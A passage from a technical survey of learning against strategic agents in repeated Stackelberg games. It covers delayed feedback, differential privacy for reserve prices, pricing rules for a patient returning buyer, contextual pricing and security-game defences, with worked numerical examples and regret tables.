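$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}2^{-i}\,T_\gamma\Big(\ln\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon_0}+i\ln 2\Big)=2\,T_\gamma\Big(\ln\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon_0}+\ln 2\Big)$$

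The length of the game does not appear in this sum. Haghtalab and colleagues use the method for security games and for a buyer with a fixed value.

It works less well when responses vary at random and the principal has to try each option many times. The principal can then spend the waiting time trying all the options still in contention. If $m$ options remain, a poor one gets at most about $D/m$ extra trials before the delayed evidence rules it out. With $K$ options, the extra trials total about $D(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K)$. For 20 options and a delay of 70, this is about 250 rounds, however long the game lasts.

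### Limiting influence with noise

With a delay, a response has no effect at first and its full effect later. The principal can instead let each response count immediately, but only very slightly. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, develop this idea for a seller who offers one copy of a good each day to that day's bidder, who may return on other days. The bidder buys at the day's price if their bid is at least that high.

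Suppose the seller charges whatever price would have earned the most from past bids. A bidder with a value of 0.4 who expects a price of 0.5 won't buy, so it loses nothing by bidding 0 instead of 0.4, and the low bid reduces later prices. The first day's bid determines the second day's price. A delay would not prevent this, because a bid of 0 is an exact myopic best response on the day it is made.

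Huang and colleagues therefore make lying costly as well as limiting what a bidder can gain from it. On a small fraction α of days, the seller draws its price at random from the multiples of α. With α = 0.1 there are 11 such prices. If a bid is more than 0.2 away from the bidder's value, at least one of these prices would make the lie cost the bidder 0.1 or more. On any given day, the seller draws that price with probability 0.1/11, so the lie costs at least 0.0009 on average. In general, a bid more than 2α from the value costs at least $\alpha^3/2$ on average.

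To limit the gain, they use *differential privacy*, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. It requires that changing one entry in a data set barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, an algorithm $A$ is (η, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets $Z$ and $Z'$ that differ in one entry and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[A(Z)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\eta}\,\Pr[A(Z')\in S]+\delta$$

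The seller gets this property by adding random noise to its records. It keeps a running total of what each price would have earned so far, and charges the price with the highest noisy total. It adds the noise to sums over blocks of days, then combines these sums to get each running total. The total for 14 days, for example, is the sum for days 1–8 plus those for days 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only about $\log T$ blocks, so this takes much less noise than adding fresh noise to each day's running total, where the first bid would affect all $T$ totals.

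Later bidders react to the prices they meet, so a change in today's bid can alter tomorrow's price, then tomorrow's bid, and so on, until the two data sets differ in many entries. The privacy of the prices therefore isn't enough to show that one bid can hardly change the bidder's future. Huang and colleagues instead use the seller's noisy records at the end of the day, which are differentially private with respect to the bids so far. Because the other bidders do not see today's outcome, today's bid can influence later prices only through these records. Everything that happens afterwards is a further calculation on the records, which cannot undo their privacy.

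For a bidder with discount factor γ, the most that a lie can gain is then about $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Bids stay within 2α of the true value if this is no more than the cost of lying:

$$\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{\alpha^{3}}{2}$$

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, η can be at most 0.000025. The noise is proportional to 1/η, which is at least 40,000 before logarithmic factors, while each day adds at most 1 to any total. The totals therefore outweigh the noise only in a very long game. The resulting regret is of order $T_\gamma^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues obtain essentially the same bound when the seller sees only whether the bidder bought.

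This regret grows faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ that Haghtalab and colleagues achieve with delays when values come from a well-behaved distribution, but the seller doesn't have to assume anything about how the values arise.

Noise also works on some agents for whom delay fails. A bidder who comes on day 1 and day 100,000, and cares equally about both, can still be bidding after any delay that leaves the seller time to use what it learns. Noise still limits how much the first bid can change the later price. If no bidder comes on more than τ days, τ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the condition above and the bidders do not need to discount. But because of the lower bound, they must be absent on most days.

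Adding noise works only for learners that pool many responses. Binary search relies on single answers, so enough noise to hide one answer would also hide what the seller wants to know, whereas a delay leaves each answer intact.

### Auctions with several bidders

When several bidders compete on the same day, noisy records are not enough, because a bid also affects who else wins and what they pay, and those bidders may behave differently when they return. To limit this effect, Huang and colleagues assume that bidders see only their own outcomes, and use *joint differential privacy*, which requires that one bidder's bid have little effect on the outcomes of all the others taken together. The bidder's own outcome can still depend on its bid, as it must in an auction.

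The seller has $m$ copies a day and $n$ bidders. Its regret is measured against a Vickrey auction with the best fixed reserve price, in which the $m$ highest bidders win and pay the highest losing bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. The seller runs a private approximation of this auction that leaves some copies unsold, so the loss is small only if the supply is large. For a regret of order $\alpha mT$, the seller needs at least about $\sqrt{n/(1-\gamma)}/\alpha^3$ copies a day. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this is more than one copy per bidder if fewer than ten million bidders come each day, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee therefore mainly shows what is possible in very large markets.

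*Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to an auction that treats groups of bidders differently. The seller estimates how values are distributed in each group from noisy records of past bids. It then runs the auction that Roger Myerson proved in 1981 would bring in the most revenue if those estimates were exact. No bidder takes part in more than $k$ rounds, and bidders do not discount.

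If values are at most $h$ and everyone else is honest, a bidder can gain at most $kh\eta(2+1/T)$ in total by lying. For $k = 10$, $h = 1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, that is about 0.02. For a standard class of distributions, the average revenue per round approaches the best possible as the game gets longer, apart from a small loss from rounding the bids.

This guarantee limits the gain from lying but not the size of the lies. A bidder might submit a bid far from its value for a gain of 0.01, and if many did so, the seller's estimates would be wrong. Abernethy and colleagues therefore give another version that has an equilibrium in which every bid is close to the bidder's value. This version makes each day's outcomes jointly private and occasionally runs an auction that punishes lies. It also relies on the assumption that the distribution of equilibrium bids changes little from one round to the next.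 A seller could not easily check this in advance, because it depends on how bidders behave under the seller's own rule.

### Whether delay is the best remedy

Haghtalab and colleagues suggest other information screens, including random delays and releasing responses out of order. They leave open whether some screens are more powerful than others, and whether one gives the lowest regret across many games and discount factors. Later work still relies on the same basic reduction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe it as the approach behind results on auctions and general games, and note that it also applies to agents that learn but forget fairly quickly.

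*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* gives a partial answer for one buyer with a fixed value. It proves that a seller can achieve regret of order $T_\gamma$, and that no rule based on menus can do better by more than a constant factor. The delayed search of Haghtalab and colleagues has regret of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. The seller improves on this by offering the buyer two options each round, such as the full good at one price and a reduced version at a lower price.

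The seller keeps each menu for a whole phase, long enough that all later rounds together count for little compared with it. A buyer who lies throughout a phase therefore loses something in every round instead of only once. If the seller has narrowed the buyer's value to a range of width $d$, the phase has to last roughly $T_\gamma\ln(1/d^2)$ rounds. Unlike in the delay recipe, the logarithm doesn't contain $T_\gamma$. The result depends on the seller being able to offer something between a sale and no sale, and it remains open whether a similar result holds for general Stackelberg games.

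## Setting prices for one returning buyer

Researchers have studied pricing for a single returning buyer more closely than any other version of this problem. The seller can't tell an honest refusal from a lie, so the proposed pricing rules differ mainly in what the seller does after a refusal. In most of them, the buyer's value $w$ stays fixed. Unless noted otherwise, the examples use $w = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so $T_\gamma = 10$.

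### Lowering the price slowly

Monotone, which starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by β after each refusal until the first sale, relies on slow cuts to keep lies small. Amin and colleagues set β to $\sqrt T/(1+\sqrt T)$, which doesn't depend on γ, and prove that the regret is at most

$$\sqrt T\,\Big(4wT_\gamma+2w\ln\tfrac1w\Big)+w$$

This is of order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$. In a game of 10,000 rounds, β is about 0.990. The buyer honestly refuses the first 23 prices, which are above 0.8, then lies by refusing the next nine before accepting 0.727. The seller loses 26 during the refusals and 725 afterwards, when it charges 0.073 too little in each of the nearly 10,000 remaining rounds.

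If the seller knows γ, it can choose a better β. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that cuts of $1/\sqrt{T_\gamma T}$ reduce the regret to order $\sqrt{T_\gamma T}+\sqrt T$. In the example, each cut is about 0.3% instead of 1%. The buyer accepts 0.776 after 80 refusals, and the seller's total loss falls from 750 to 300.

Choosing the cuts more cleverly would not help much more. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that any rule of this kind, however it spaces its prices, has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{T-\sqrt T}$ for some value of $w$, even if the buyer is honest. Suppose that $w$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and that the seller goes from 1 down to 0.5 in $n$ equal steps. The refusals cost it $n/3$ on average. The accepted price is half a step too low on average, which costs $1/(4n)$ in each of the remaining rounds. The total is about

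$$\frac n3+\frac{T}{4n}$$

Adding steps raises the first term and lowers the second. The total loss is smallest with about $0.87\sqrt T$ steps, where it is about $0.58\sqrt T$. Making the steps unequal only increases the second term, because a buyer's value is more likely to fall in a wide gap and the seller loses more when it does. To make the loss grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$, the seller has to be able to raise its price after a sale.

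### Repeating a refused price

Binary search does raise its price, but it treats a refusal and an acceptance as equally costly mistakes. For a seller they are very different. An offer slightly above $w$ loses the whole sale, while an offer slightly below it loses only the difference. Kleinberg and Leighton's fast search for honest buyers takes advantage of this. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and a step of 1/2, and then works in phases:

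1. The seller starts at the bottom of the range and raises the price by one step after each sale, until the buyer refuses or only the top of the range is left.
2. The new range runs from the last accepted price to the next price up.
3. The seller squares the step, so it goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on.
4. Once the range is narrower than $1/T$, the seller charges the bottom of it for the rest of the game.

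An honest buyer with $w$ = 0.8 accepts 0.5 and 0.75 and refuses 0.8125. In the next phase it accepts twelve prices between 0.754 and 0.797 before refusing 0.801. Over 10,000 rounds the seller loses about 3.5 in total, compared with about 5.3 under binary search. Each phase has at most one refusal, and the more sales a phase has, the less the seller loses on each. The number of phases is about $\log_2\log_2 T$, which is 3.7 for 10,000 rounds and only 4.3 for a million.

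A patient buyer would defeat this rule with one early refusal. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore add a penalty and call the new rule penalized fast search (PFS). After a refusal, the seller repeats the same price until the buyer accepts it or has refused it $r$ times in a row. A buyer with $w$ = 0.8 could accept the opening price of 0.5 and gain 0.3 at once. If it has to refuse 32 times before the price falls, its later gains are worth at most $0.8\,\gamma^{32}/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.27, even if the good is then free. The threat works only if the seller carries it out, and *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who can't commit to doing so.

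With $K=\lceil\log_2\log_2 T\rceil+1$ phases, the regret of PFS is at most

$$(wr+1)\,K+\frac{(1+\gamma)\,\gamma^{r}}{2(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{r})}\,T$$

The first term is mostly the cost of the repeated refusals, which honest buyers cause too. The second is the cost of the small lies that remain. After a false refusal the seller never again charges more than the refused price, so even a tiny lie costs it something in every later round. The seller therefore has to keep these lies smaller in longer games, which takes an $r$ of order $T_\gamma\log T$. In the example, the best choice for 10,000 rounds is $r$ = 74, which guarantees a regret of at most 340. For a million rounds it is $r$ = 116, which guarantees at most 610. In general the regret is of order $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$. The seller has to know $T$ and an upper limit on γ.

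Mohri and Muñoz Medina also write that no repetition is needed when γ is at most 1/2, and that the regret is then of order $\log\log T$. Their formula doesn't support this, because with $r$ = 1 its second term grows in proportion to $T$. As a counterexample, a buyer with $w$ = 0.51 and γ = 0.4 refuses the opening price of 0.5, as it would under binary search, and never pays more than 0.5 afterwards, so the seller's regret is at least 0.01 in every round.

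### Simulated buyers

Mohri and Muñoz Medina compared PFS with Monotone in simulations. They gave the buyer a true value and a list of false ones, from 0.03 up to the true value in steps of 0.03. The buyer imitated an honest buyer with each value on the list. They kept the imitation that earned the buyer the most and recorded the seller's regret.

In one set of runs, neither rule used γ, and PFS repeated a refused price $\log T$ times. In the other set, the seller knew γ and used it to choose $r$ and β. PFS had far lower regret than Monotone in both sets. Its regret looked almost flat as the game grew longer, while Monotone's kept rising. Knowing γ made little difference to PFS's results.

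Restricting the buyer to imitation is a mild assumption here, because under either rule any sensible series of answers is what an honest buyer with some lower value would give. The spacing of the list matters more, because it leaves out false values very close to the true one, which are the lies that a penalty is least able to prevent. A buyer with $w$ = 0.8 who pretended that its value was 0.79 could cost the seller 100 over 10,000 rounds, and the simulations would not have shown it.

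### Going back above a refused price

PFS needs long penalties because the seller never reconsiders a refusal. Drutsa analyses a rule called PRRFES, which lets the seller reconsider. It keeps the shrinking steps and repeated offers of PFS, but after a refusal the seller offers the last accepted price for a set number of rounds and ignores the buyer's answers. The seller then starts a new phase from that price with a smaller step, and may go past the refused price.

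Let $q$ be the last accepted price (or 0 if there is none) and $p$ the current offer. With $r$ = 29 and γ = 0.9, Drutsa's inequality implies that the buyer will refuse $p$ only if

$$w<p+(p-q)$$

Any buyer worth less than 1 might refuse the opening price of 0.5, so a buyer with $w$ = 0.8 might lie. Suppose it refuses 0.5 all 29 times. The seller then gives the good away for two rounds and starts again from 0 with a step of 1/4. Only a buyer worth less than 0.5 would refuse 0.25, so this buyer accepts. Only a buyer worth less than 0.75 would refuse 0.5, so it now accepts the price it refused before. It might lie again at 0.75, but that lie would also last only one phase, because the seller starts the next phase from 0.5 and moves up by 1/16 at a time.

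At the end of a phase with step $s$, the last accepted price is less than $2s$ below $w$. The seller charges that price for $1/s$ rounds, so this part of the phase costs it at most 2, however long it lasts. The sales during the search cost about 2 more, and the refusals cost $rw$. The total regret is at most

$$(rw+4)\,(\log_2\log_2T+2)$$

In the example this is 156 for 10,000 rounds and 172 for a million. The penalty $r$ no longer depends on $T$, so for a fixed γ the regret grows only as $\log\log T$. No rule that posts one price at a time can improve on that rate, even against honest buyers. The rule also works when the seller doesn't know how long the game will last, which Drutsa considers the realistic case for ad exchanges. But the seller needs some idea of γ to set $r$, which is of order $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$.

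Under Drutsa's analysis, the seller has some choice in how long the penalty lasts. Shorter penalties permit larger lies, and the best balance depends on γ. At γ = 0.95, for example, the seller can reduce $r$ from 72 to as low as 59 and still have a guarantee.

A price that falls and then climbs past its old level may confuse buyers, so Drutsa also designed prePRRFES, under which the price never falls. The price starts at 0 and rises by one step with every acceptance. If the buyer refuses $r$ times in a row, the seller holds the price there for a while and then starts raising it again in smaller steps. The buyer now uses refusals to stop the price from rising past $w$. If the buyer accepts one time too many, the price stays above $w$ and the seller never makes another sale.

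The number of repeats, $r$, therefore has to fall between two limits. If $r$ is too small, a patient buyer refuses early to keep the price very low. If it is too large, a buyer would rather accept now and lose all later purchases than wait through the refusals. For γ = 0.9, $r$ has to be between 16 and 21. Drutsa's proof needs γ to be above about 0.618, which guarantees a whole number between the limits. The rule is therefore unsuitable for very impatient buyers, who are the easiest to handle under other rules. For patient enough buyers, its regret also grows as $\log\log T$.

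### Binary search with a margin for lies

Haghtalab and colleagues apply their delay method to this problem in a rule called BatchedBinarySearch. It keeps a range from $\ell$ to $u$ that always contains $w$, and repeats these steps until the range is narrower than $1/T$:

1. The seller sets ε to a quarter of the width of the range and offers the midpoint $p$.
2. If the buyer accepts, $\ell$ becomes $p-\varepsilon$. If it refuses, $u$ becomes $p+\varepsilon$.
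3. For the next $T_\gamma\ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$ rounds, the seller charges a safe price that it chose before hearing this answer.
4. It then sets the next safe price to $\ell-\varepsilon$, or to 0 if that is negative.

The wait ensures that the buyer lies only at prices within ε of $w$, and the ε margin in step 2 allows for such lies. Ordinary halving would move $\ell$ or $u$ all the way to $p$. In the following run, the buyer lies once.

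| Step | Range for $w$ | Offer | ε | Answer | New range | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes | 0.25 to 1 | 37 rounds at 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | no (a lie) | 0.25 to 0.8125 | 40 rounds at 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.8125 | 0.531 | 0.141 | yes | 0.391 to 0.8125 | 43 rounds at 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.391 to 0.8125 | 0.602 | 0.105 | yes | 0.496 to 0.8125 | 46 rounds at 0.25 |
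| 5 | 0.496 to 0.8125 | 0.654 | 0.079 | yes | 0.575 to 0.8125 | 49 rounds at 0.391 |

In step 1, refusing would cost the buyer 0.3, which is more than ε, so it accepts. In step 2, refusing costs 0.175, slightly less than ε, so the guarantee allows it. With ordinary halving, the seller would now conclude that $w$ is at most 0.625 and would lose at least 0.175 in every later round. With the margin, the top of the range moves only to 0.8125 and still includes 0.8. By step 5 the seller is offering more than the price that the buyer falsely refused. (The formula for the wait is a little cautious. After 40 rounds a lie can bring in at most about 0.13, so a buyer would not really give up 0.175 for it.)

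This safety slows the search, since the range shrinks by a quarter at each step instead of a half. The early waits are also expensive. In the table, the seller gives the good away for 77 rounds, which costs it 62. The total regret is of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. The $\log T$ term comes from the search offers, about half of which the buyer refuses.

### Offering a reduced version

Under every rule so far, the seller loses a whole sale when the offer is too high. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* avoids this by always offering something the buyer will take. If the range for $w$ runs from $\ell$ to $u$, with width $d$, the seller offers the full good at $\ell+d^2/2$, or a share $1-d$ of it at $(1-d)\ell$. The share may be a lower level of service or a probability of getting the good. At these prices, a myopic buyer prefers the full good exactly when $w$ is above the midpoint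 of the range.

Suppose the seller's range for $w$ is 0.7 to 1, and it offers the buyer the full good for 0.745 or 70% of it for 0.49. If $w$ = 0.8, the buyer gains 0.055 from the full good and 0.07 from the smaller share, so it takes the share. The seller learns that $w$ is below 0.85 and loses 0.31 in that round. If it had offered only the full good at 0.85, the buyer would have refused, and the seller would have learned the same thing but lost 0.8. The loss from a wrong guess shrinks as the range narrows, which is why the regret of order $T_\gamma$ doesn't grow with the length of the game.

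The seller offers the same menu for a whole phase. If the buyer switches between the two options partway through the phase, the seller stops selling to it altogether. This is a severe punishment for what might be a mistake, and the proof assumes that the buyer never makes mistakes.

The paper also compares learning from the buyer's choices with asking the buyer for its value. The seller could commit to a schedule of prices and amounts for each value the buyer might report, then ask for the report before the first round. For any rule that learns from menu choices, some schedule makes honesty optimal and earns at least as much. Likewise, for any schedule that makes honesty optimal, some menu rule earns at least as much. The same equivalence holds for ordinary price offers if the schedule provides either the whole good or none of it in every round. A seller who can commit therefore can't earn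 more by asking for the buyer's value than by choosing its offers well.

### Values that change every round

When the buyer's value is drawn afresh each round, one answer reveals little, so the seller has to try each price many times. Phased, a rule from Amin and colleagues, divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In a phase of $n$ rounds, the seller tries each price $n^\alpha$ times, with α between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, and then offers the best price for the remaining rounds. With ten prices and a phase of about a million rounds, the trials take up 1% of the phase if α = 1/2 and 31% if α = 3/4.

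The regret is of order $T^\alpha+T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the revenue lost to the trials, and the second is the revenue lost to lies. For a million rounds and $T_\gamma$ = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, α = 1/2 gives 1,000 + 10,000 and α = 3/4 gives about 31,600 + 460. The best α is about 0.58, where both terms are near 2,900, but the seller has to know γ to find it.

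Phased requires a finite list of prices and a demand curve without sudden drops. If a buyer's value were nearly always just above 0.5, the buyer would gain little from buying at 0.5, but the seller's revenue at that price would depend entirely on the purchase. A tiny lie could then greatly harm the seller. If demand changes smoothly, only a small share of the buyer's values lie close enough to any given price for a small lie to be worthwhile.

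Haghtalab and colleagues use the same fact in a rule with lower regret, a delayed version of an algorithm called successive elimination:

1. The seller divides the range from 0 to 1 into about $T^{1/4}$ evenly spaced prices.
2. It offers each remaining price in turn.
3. It estimates the revenue from each price using only answers that are at least $D$ rounds old, with a margin for chance and a further margin for lies.
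4. It drops any price whose highest plausible revenue is below the lowest plausible revenue of another, and returns to step 2.

The delay $D$ is chosen so that lies cost about 1 in total over the whole game. With evenly spread values, γ = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, $D$ is 116. The regret is of order $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and $T_\gamma$ = 100, that is 1,000 + 100 by the same rough estimate as before. The buyer's patience, $T_\gamma$, now adds to the regret instead of appearing as a power. The proof also assumes that revenue has a single peak and falls at a steady enough rate on both sides of it.

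The margins in step 3 are wide, so the rule needs many rounds to work. With 10,000 rounds and ten prices, each price gets about 1,000 trials, and the seller drops one only if two estimates differ by more than 0.27. When values are evenly spread, the best price earns 0.25 a round and the worst earns nothing, so the seller would probably still be trying all ten prices at the end, earning an average of 0.165 a round. A practical version would need tighter margins.

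### Choosing a rule

The table gives each rule's regret without constants. For the last two rules it also leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Rule | What the seller needs | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | $T$ | $T_\gamma\sqrt T$ |
| Monotone, adjusted to γ | $T$ and γ | $\sqrt{T_\gamma T}+\sqrt T$ |
| PFS | $T$ and an upper limit on γ | $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$ |
| PRRFES | an upper limit on γ | $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma\log\log T$ |
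| BatchedBinarySearch | $T$ and γ | $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$ |
| Menus with two options | γ, and a reduced version to sell | $T_\gamma$ |
| Lower bound for any posted prices, fixed value | | $\max(T_\gamma/12,\;C\log\log T)$ |
| Phased (value changes) | a finite price list and smooth demand | $T^\alpha+T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$ |
| Delayed successive elimination (value changes) | $T$, γ and smooth demand with a single peak in revenue | $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$ |

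Mohri and Muñoz Medina obtain the lower bound by combining the bound that Amin and colleagues proved for patient buyers with Kleinberg and Leighton's bound for honest buyers, in which $C$ is a constant.

If $T_\gamma$ stays fixed as the game gets longer, PRRFES has the best possible rate for posted prices. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that their rule does better once $T_\gamma$ is at least of order $\log T$, because its bound avoids the factor $\log\log T$. That factor is small in any real game, though, and constants can matter more. The next table shows the seller's losses, calculated from the formulas, for $w$ = 0.8 and a million rounds, when a seller who knew $w$ could earn 800,000. The Monotone rows are actual losses against the buyer's best plan, and the other rows are upper bounds from the proofs.

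| Rule | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 7,900 | 400,000 |
| Monotone, adjusted to γ | 3,000 | 31,000 |
| PFS | 610 | 64,000 |
| PRRFES | 170 | 38,000 |
| BatchedBinarySearch | 260 | 43,000 |

For the less patient buyer, the search rules are far better than the rules that only lower the price. For the more patient buyer, with $T_\gamma$ = 1,000, the adjusted version of Monotone loses less than any search rule guarantees. The search rules may lose less in practice than their guarantees allow, but a seller who wants a proven limit has little reason to prefer them for this buyer. Without the adjustment, Monotone loses half of the possible revenue, because its regret bound is useful only when $T_\gamma$ is well below $\sqrt T$.

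PRRFES is the natural choice when the seller doesn't know how long the buyer will stay. When $T_\gamma$ is close to $T$, the seller should draw one price at random and keep it instead of using any of these rules.

### Prices that depend on the item

An ad exchange rarely sells the same thing twice, because the value of a slot depends on features such as the web page, the user and the time of day. The seller wants to set a price for each combination of these features, which researchers call contextual pricing.

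Differences in item features can greatly reduce what a buyer loses by lying. Suppose an item has a quality $z$ between 0 and 1, and the buyer values it at $0.8z$. The seller knows that value is proportional to quality but doesn't know the factor of 0.8. If the seller offers an item of quality 1 at 0.5, a false refusal costs the buyer 0.3. If it offers an item of quality 0.1 at 0.05, a false refusal costs only 0.03, yet a trusting seller draws the same conclusion, that the factor is below 0.5. The buyer can therefore lie about low-quality items to get lower prices on high-quality ones. If the buyer is willing to lose up to $\varepsilon$ on a lie, its answer about an item of quality $z$ can shift the estimate of the factor by up to $\varepsilon/z$, so the seller should give less weight to answers about low-quality items.

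A seller could instead run a separate search for each kind of item, so that a lie about one kind doesn't affect the others. This also makes the buyer less patient in each search. If there are ten kinds and they come up in turn, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per round becomes $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, between items of the same kind. However, the seller has to start each of the ten searches from scratch, and when items have many features, there are quickly too many kinds to manage.

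*Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (2020) takes the first approach. It studies repeated second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. Each buyer's value for an item is the sum of the item's features, weighted by the buyer's private preferences, plus random noise. Honest bidding is best in a single auction of this type, but not when the seller uses the bids to set later reserve prices. The seller has to change those prices because the features change.

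Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang (2019), in *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise*, drop the assumption that the seller knows the noise distribution. They design a learning rule for honest bidders, then a version for bidders who discount the future and may lie. In the second version, the seller sometimes picks one buyer at random and lets only that buyer bid. A buyer who bids too low in such a round may lose an item it wanted even though no one else is bidding. Huang and colleagues' randomly chosen prices penalize lying in a similar way. In 2020, Drutsa studied a single strategic buyer without assuming a particular formula linking features to value.

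With several buyers, the outcome also depends on how they respond to one another. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) proposes a measure for this, strategy-robust regret, which is based on the seller's worst result that could arise when all the buyers pursue their own interests. The idea comes from the "price of anarchy", which measures how much a system loses when everyone in it acts selfishly. Low strategy-robust regret protects the seller even if it cannot predict which pattern of behaviour the buyers will settle into.

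Buyers can also lie about their features. In *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025), the seller charges two groups different prices, and a buyer in one group may claim to belong to the other. The seller can't remove this motive by waiting longer to use the buyer's answers, because the false claim gets the buyer a lower price in the same round.

A platform that charges a fee on other people's sales has even less control. It sees how much people trade and at what price, but both depend on supply as well as demand. If sales and prices rise together, for instance, the platform might wrongly conclude that buyers don't mind paying more, when in fact they want more of the good. *From Confounding to Learning* (2025) studies how to set fees while learning about demand in this setting. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2024) study a version in which buyers also look ahead.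 They use the platform's own fee changes as instruments, which are changes that affect what buyers pay but have no other connection with what they want. This works only if buyers respond honestly to the changes. A buyer who expects today's purchases to affect tomorrow's fee has the same reason to hold back as one who faces a seller directly.

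## Learning when the agent has many possible responses

A buyer can only accept or refuse, and a single number, $w$, determines all its honest answers. In many Stackelberg games, the agent chooses among dozens of responses, and the principal has to learn which one the agent prefers for each of a huge range of the principal's actions. Delay still keeps the agent's errors small, but in these games even a small error can do the principal a lot of harm.

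### Where small errors do damage

Suppose a defender has one guard to protect two targets. The defender covers target 1 with probability $x_1$ and target 2 with probability $x_2$, where $x_1+x_2=1$. On average, the attacker gains $1-x_1$ from hitting target 1 and $0.8(1-x_2)$ from hitting target 2. The defender gets 1 if it stops the attack, 0.9 if an attack on target 2 succeeds, and 0 if an attack on target 1 succeeds.

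A response's *best-response region* is the set of principal actions to which that response is the best reply. Here the attacker prefers target 1 when $x_1$ is below 5/9 (about 0.556) and target 2 when it is above. At $x_1$ = 0.56, an honest attacker hits target 2 and the defender earns 0.944. If the attacker hits target 1 instead, it loses only 0.008, but the defender's payoff falls to 0.56.

A price just below $w$ has the same weakness, because the buyer gives up almost nothing by refusing it, while the seller loses the whole sale. But the seller has only one border to find, and it knows that lowering the price is always the safe direction. With many targets, each region can share a border with every other region, and these borders are surfaces in a high-dimensional space. The attacker can give a false answer anywhere along them, so a learner that tries to trace them may go wrong at every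 step.

Haghtalab and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. With *pointwise* errors, an ε-approximate best response always gives the principal nearly the payoff it expected:

$$|u(x,y)-u(x,\mathrm{br}(x))|\le\lambda\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } y\in\mathrm{BR}^{\varepsilon}(x)$$

where λ is small when ε is small. With *bounded-region* errors, the agent gives its myopic best response except in narrow zones, usually near borders, and inside those zones nothing limits the harm. In the two-target game with ε = 0.01, the zone runs from $x_1$ = 0.550 to $x_1$ = 0.561.

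| Setting | What a small error can change | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing when values vary at random | a sale, if the value is very close to the price | pointwise, on average |
| Strategic classification | how far the agent alters its data | pointwise |
| Security games | which target the attacker hits, near a border | bounded-region |
| Finite games | which response the agent gives, near a border | bounded-region |

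Pointwise errors require a learner that still works when payoffs are slightly wrong. Bounded-region errors are harder to handle because the principal's best action often lies exactly on a border, as in the two-target game.

### One defence that is best for every target

In the general security game, the defender protects $n$ targets and chooses the probability $x_y$ of covering each target $y$. The set of possible defences, $X$, must be convex, and the defender must always be free to guard a target less. These conditions allow for patrols that cover several sites at once. Each player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker hits and how likely the defender is to cover it. Raising that probability always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

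The attacker's payoff $v^y$ from each target must also fall by between $1/C$ and $C$ units for each extra unit of cover, for some constant $C$. If the attacker would ever hit a target, it must still be willing to do so when the cover there reaches some minimum level $W$. Without such conditions, a target might be attractive only under a set of defences too small to find.

Haghtalab and colleagues call a defence *conservative* if it guards only targets that are best responses for the attacker. If we add a third target to the example, worth $0.3(1-x_3)$ to the attacker, then the defence (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is not conservative. The attacker gets 0.5 from target 1, 0.48 from target 2 and 0.27 from target 3, so only target 1 is a best response, but the defence also guards the other two. The defender could reduce the cover on target 2 to 0.375 and on target 3 to zero without giving the attacker more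 than 0.5, which would free 12.5% of the guard's time.

Each conservative defence corresponds to one level of the attacker's best payoff, $b$. The defender covers each target just enough to bring the attacker's payoff there down to $b$, and ignores any target worth less than $b$ unguarded. If target $y$ is worth $a_y(1-x_y)$ to the attacker, then

$$x_y=\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{b}{a_y}\Big\}$$

Lowering $b$ raises the cover on every guarded target, and every target that was a best response remains one. The defender therefore does at least as well wherever it previously wanted the attack to happen, and it may gain new targets to steer the attacker towards. Its best choice is the lowest $b$ it can afford. With one guard and the three targets above, this is where

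$$(1-b)+\Big(1-\frac{b}{0.8}\Big)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\tfrac49\approx0.444$$

The defender covers target 1 with probability 0.556 and target 2 with probability 0.444, and leaves target 3 uncovered because it is worth only 0.3.

The best conservative defence for the defender, $x^*$, therefore also leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff, even when their interests aren't opposed. The defender can remove the waste from any other optimal defence without losing anything, so it only needs to look for $x^*$.

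This makes the learning problem much easier. The defender's payoff jumps at every border, but the attacker's best payoff changes continuously, and the defences that keep that payoff at or below any given level form a single convex set. The defence $x^*$ also lies in the best-response region of every target that a rational attacker would hit, so the defender needs one search instead of one for each target. The defender's own payoffs matter only at the end, when it picks which of the tied targets it would rather have attacked.

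### Using each attack as a cut

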